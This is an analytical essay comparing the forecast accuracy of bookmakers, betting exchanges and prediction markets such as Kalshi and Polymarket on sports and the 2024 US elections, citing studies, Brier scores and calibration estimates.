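Economists first compared Betfair's odds with bookmakers' a few years after the exchange opened. *Market Efficiency in Person-to-Person Betting* (Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams, 2006) covered 799 horse races and found less favourite-longshot bias on Betfair. *Prediction Accuracy of Different Market Structures* (Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch, 2010) found that Betfair's odds predicted the results of 5,478 soccer matches better than bookmakers' odds did. Betfair's odds were also slightly more accurate in Brown's racing data from 2011.

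These studies scored published odds, which can differ from what a bookmaker believes. In the Manchester City example, the odds implied 77.6% although the bookmaker knew the chance was 80%. An exchange price of 79 cents would have a better Brier score on average, even if nobody on the exchange knew more than the bookmaker. Betfair's odds were therefore better forecasts for someone who sees only the published numbers, but their lead is weaker evidence that Betfair's customers knew more than the bookmakers' traders.

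### American sport since 2025

Two comparisons of the 2025 NFL season cover the same number of games, 285, and reach opposite conclusions.

In the undergraduate thesis *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, Cotti (2026) collected win probabilities from Kalshi and DraftKings at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi's Brier score was slightly better, but the gap was only marginally significant and largely disappeared once Cotti controlled for differences in how the two platforms spread their probabilities between 0% and 100%.

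*Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, an anonymous online project, found that bookmakers forecast games better than Polymarket. The average of seven sportsbooks had a Brier score of 0.210, compared with 0.222 for both Polymarket and ESPN's model. Giving both teams 50% in every game would have scored 0.250.

The second result is suspicious because the gap is so large. If the sportsbooks' probabilities were exactly right, Polymarket's would have to be about 11 points off in a typical game to fall 0.012 behind. The project's own explanation is more likely. Polymarket's markets open weeks before a game, while sportsbooks set their closing odds just before kick-off. In the fifth week, Houston's chance of winning at Baltimore rose on Polymarket from 20.5% to 53.5% before the game, and Houston won. Scoring the early price instead of the late one for that game alone would account for about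 an eighth of the gap.

Cotti's comparison is better designed because it compares the platforms at the same times before each game. Oddly, both platforms became less accurate as the games approached. More news should improve a forecast, as it did in the 1,438 basketball games, but with only 285 games, a few late upsets could reverse the pattern.

Bookmaker and prediction market prices are usually so close that it is hard to tell from a small sample which forecasts better. *From Betting to Trading*, Doshi's analysis for the research firm Blockworks, tracked two games on Kalshi and FanDuel. The average difference before the game was 0.54 percentage points in a college basketball final and 1.40 points in an NFL playoff game between Buffalo and Denver. If one platform gave the exact probability in every game and the other were always 1.4 points off, it would take roughly 20,000 evenly matched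 games to show the difference with Brier scores.

Polymarket has more events to study. *Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Reichenbach and Walther, 2025) used more than 124 million of its trades and found its prices slightly more accurate than bookmakers' odds. So the better evidence leans towards open markets in sport, but few readers of a forecast would notice the difference.

### The 2024 presidential election

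The gap in accuracy is clearer for elections, though it is mostly between markets and polls. Crane and Strumpf scored eight forecasters daily from October 7 to November 5, 2024, the last month of the US presidential campaign. For the bookmakers, they took each day's median odds from about two dozen British firms and removed the margin by simple division. Three of the eight forecasters were statistical models based on polls.

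| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| PredictIt ($850 cap) | 0.219 | Only two states listed |
| Silver Bulletin (poll model) | 0.241 | No state forecasts scored |
| The Economist (poll model) | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| FiveThirtyEight (poll model) | 0.252 | 0.230 |

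In the national race, the bookmakers were 0.003 behind Betfair and 0.006 ahead of Kalshi, small gaps compared with their 0.062 lead over the best poll model. In the battleground states, they did worst of the four large markets, 0.013 behind Kalshi.

The national race is only one event, however, even though it was scored on 30 days. Because Donald Trump won, the ranking roughly follows the probability each forecaster gave him. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the poll models averaged 50% to 51%. If Harris had won, a steady forecast of 59.5% for Trump would have scored 0.354, worse than the 0.25 that a steady 50% scores whoever wins. In 2016, PredictIt's price for Trump was 22 cents on the day before he won.

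Kalshi scored better than the bookmakers in six of the seven battleground states, mostly because its prices for Trump there were a little higher. Trump won all seven, and polling errors tend to go the same way in every state, so these results add less evidence than they seem to.

Senate races are a better test, since each party won some of them. On the seven races that the bookmakers priced, Kalshi scored 0.143 and the bookmakers 0.156. On all 19 that Kalshi listed, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, FiveThirtyEight 0.094 and The Economist 0.108. Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight therefore shrank to 0.004 in the contests that depended least on Trump.

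Crane and Strumpf also imagined a trader who followed one forecaster and each day bought whichever side of a Kalshi contract was underpriced according to that forecast. On the national race, The Economist's model always gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did, so a trader who followed it would have bought Harris every day and lost their whole stake. A trader who followed the bookmakers would have made 33 cents per dollar on the national race and lost 45 cents per dollar in the battleground states. This test has the same weakness as the Brier scores because it depends on the same few results.

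The favorite in New York betting markets won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940. Scientific polls began only in 1935, so there are hardly any other forecasts from that period to compare with the markets.

### Who traded on Kalshi, and who set the price

Critics argued in 2024 that the markets favoured Trump because the bettors were young men who like cryptocurrency. Crane and Strumpf tested this claim using anonymous records from Kalshi of every trade in its election markets between October 4 and election day.

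The traders were disproportionately young and male, as critics had said. About 86% were men, and 52% were under 30, compared with 20% of eligible voters. But most of the money came from places that voted heavily for Harris. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader's home area gave Trump only 28% of the two-party vote, yet 60% of the volume went to Republican positions.

Traders who were barely active behaved very differently from those who traded constantly:

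| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Share of presidential bets on Trump | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27.4% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56.2% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 58.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68.2% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 63.5% | +1.5% |

So a few hundred accounts did almost four-fifths of the trading. The returns partly reflect who won, so Crane and Strumpf also compared the prices each group paid in the presidential markets with how often its bets won. People who traded once paid prices implying a 43.8% chance of winning and won 27.5% of the time. The most active group paid prices implying 51.8% and won 50.8% of the time. Those accounts mostly bought both sides, so their result depends much less on who won the election.

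The most active traders also showed no clear tendency to bet in line with their neighbours' politics. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those in areas ten points more Republican put about five points more of their money on Republicans. Among people with more than 100 trades, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Crane and Strumpf present these results as direct support for the marginal-trader hypothesis, which they say no earlier study of a big election market had provided. They give good evidence that casual traders' politics didn't distort Kalshi's price, but they don't show that its active traders worked out the right price themselves. Kalshi's price closely followed those of Polymarket, Betfair and the bookmakers, and a firm that copied those prices and traded on both sides would look just like the accounts in the bottom row. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that their data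 can't separate copying from independent pricing.

Active traders who mostly bought one side paid prices that implied a 51.0% chance and won 59.6% of the time, but one election isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky. The same question applies to Polymarket's price. One trader using several accounts on Polymarket built a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million, and Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap the trader caused. If it was a large part, Polymarket's best score in the table was partly due to one person who turned out to be right.

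Kalshi has an obvious interest in these findings. Anyone can check the accuracy scores against prices that were public at the time, but checking the findings about traders requires Kalshi's records.

### Small markets and capped markets

Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House races on October 31, less than a week before the election. They drew $236,000, less than $10,000 per race, compared with $10.1 million for the 19 Senate races. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the House races and Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than giving each candidate a 50% chance. Kalshi beat the model in only four of the 24. On the 16 races that Polymarket listed, it scored 0.229, slightly worse than Kalshi's 0.223.

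The same happened with forecasts of which party would control the House. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.233, Polymarket 0.261 and Kalshi 0.264. That contract had drawn $424,000, more than all the individual races combined but far less than the presidential contracts.

It makes sense that so little money produced a poor forecast, but the result could also be bad luck, as Crane and Strumpf point out, because it covers only six days of prices in 24 races, all decided on the same night. The comparison didn't include bookmakers, so it isn't evidence about how well they forecast.

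PredictIt's score fits the theory that caps on stakes make prices worse. It gave Trump an average chance of 53%, between the poll models and the other markets. A study by Clinton and Huang, which Kalshi's spokesperson dismissed, points the other way. They examined the political markets on several exchanges over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and rated 93% of PredictIt's markets as accurate, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

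Crane and Strumpf compared the exchanges on the same contests, while Clinton and Huang examined every political market that each exchange offered. An exchange that lists many obscure or unpredictable questions will look worse in Clinton and Huang's comparison, even if its prices on shared questions are better. On the two Senate races that both PredictIt and Kalshi listed, the exchanges' Brier scores were 0.119 and 0.117, respectively, so the cap seems to have made little difference there.

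### Where open-market prices mislead

An open market's price can be a good forecast on average and still be wrong in predictable ways. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured these errors using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated a calibration slope, b, for each combination of topic and time left before the result. To correct a price, one converts it to odds, such as 70 to 30 for a price of 70 cents, and raises that ratio to the power b. A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction, a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

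| Kalshi topic | 12 to 24 hours before close | One week to one month before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

At 70 cents, the ratio is 70/30, or 2.33. A political contract at that price a week or more before the result has a slope of 1.83. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives a ratio of 4.71, which is a chance of 82.5%. A weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour has a slope of 0.69, so its chance is only about 64%. These examples leave out a second correction, for whether Yes is generally overpriced.

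Sports prices needed almost no correction in the last two days, which may partly explain why comparisons with sportsbooks come out so close. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on Polymarket as well, where the average slope was 1.45. But many political contracts depended on the same few elections, and Le calculates that about half of the differences between slopes on Kalshi are statistical noise.

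In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of the largest trades were further from the truth than those of single-contract trades, with a slope of 1.74 compared with 1.19. This is the opposite of what might be expected from Easley and O'Hara's model, in which larger trades tend to come from better-informed people. The difference was not reliable on Polymarket, and nobody has established its cause.

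In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win sports events. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as the close approached. That fits Whelan's finding that Betfair customers paid far too much for bets on late comebacks. A price from before the game is therefore a safer forecast than one from the closing minutes.

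Parlay prices are poor forecasts. Moshrefi found that Kalshi parlays on several games cost more than the prices of their separate bets multiplied together, and that the excess grew with the number of bets. For unrelated games, multiplying the separate prices therefore gives a better forecast than the parlay's price.

Favourite-longshot bias on open markets depends heavily on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the return on Polymarket contracts bought for less than ten cents in three ways:

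| What counts equally | Average return on contracts under 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every event | +4.1% |

One event can contain dozens of contracts, such as one for each person who might win an award. Longshots did worst in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most money, which the first two methods weight more heavily. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency. In sport, bets on longshots made money under both methods, whereas bookmakers' customers usually lose money on them.

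Trading costs may explain part of the loss on longshots. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) found that on the cheapest tenth of Polymarket's contracts, the best offer was typically 6.5% to 9% away from the midpoint. Someone who pays 7% more than a contract is worth loses 6.5% on average, about the same as the loss per contract in the table. Trading costs can't be the full explanation, because people who posted their own offers and waited also lost money on longshots.

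These losses imply only small forecasting errors. If buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 19.3% on average, the event's real chance is about 4%, so the price is off by about one percentage point. A 12-point error on a 70-cent political contract matters far more to someone reading the price as a probability, although a trader who bought that contract would profit on average.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

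Bookmakers and open markets are not separate forecasters, though all of these comparisons treat them that way. Bookmakers can copy exchange prices, and market makers on exchanges can copy bookmakers. If one copied the other perfectly, their Brier scores would be identical, and the tie would not show how well either would forecast alone.

It is also hard to tell who copies whom. Aktuğ and Torul checked prices every five minutes during the 2024 campaign. Betfair's price changed in 5.4% of the intervals and Polymarket's in 1.1%, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% for the sportsbooks. When a gunman shot at Trump on a Saturday evening in July, the exchanges reacted at once, while the sportsbooks' odds stayed out of date until their staff changed them.

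The leader also changed over time. Around the June debate between Trump and Joe Biden, the bookmaker William Hill contributed most to price changes, at about 32%, while Polymarket contributed 3%. In the last month, Polymarket contributed 44% and the newly opened Kalshi 41%. The estimates are very uncertain. For the whole campaign, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's share runs from 2% to 84%.

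In the two games that Doshi followed, whether FanDuel or Kalshi adjusted its odds first also varied. FanDuel raised Arizona's chances about 18 hours before the college final, and Kalshi followed roughly seven hours later. During the game, FanDuel reacted more slowly than Kalshi as Michigan pulled ahead. Five days before the NFL game, FanDuel gave Buffalo a 53.7% chance of winning and Kalshi gave it 48%. By kick-off, both were near 48%.

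Arbitrage bettors also push the prices together, but Doshi estimates that trading costs cancel the profit from any gap between Kalshi and FanDuel of less than about 2.75 percentage points. Bookmakers' limits on arbitrage bettors should let larger gaps last longer. Aktuğ and Torul report an average gap of 6.2 points between platforms during the campaign, but they didn't remove the bookmakers' margins, so part of that gap comes from the margins rather than from different forecasts.

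The comparison also depends on how much money is traded. A study of only the most heavily traded games favours the exchange, because a bookmaker can still price a minor match that hardly anyone trades. Flepp and colleagues found this effect when they compared the odds that soccer bettors could get, and the House races suggest that it also applies to accuracy.

The type of bookmaker may matter as much as the difference between a bookmaker and an exchange. DraftKings limits skilled bettors, and the median odds of two dozen British firms mostly reflect companies that do the same. A book-balancing bookmaker learns from skilled customers much as an exchange does, and the Asian handicap odds that such firms specialize in give efficient forecasts of soccer matches. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of Kalshi or Polymarket with Pinnacle's closing odds on the same games. If those prices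 usually differ by only a percentage point or two, such a comparison would need many thousands of games to show which forecasts better.
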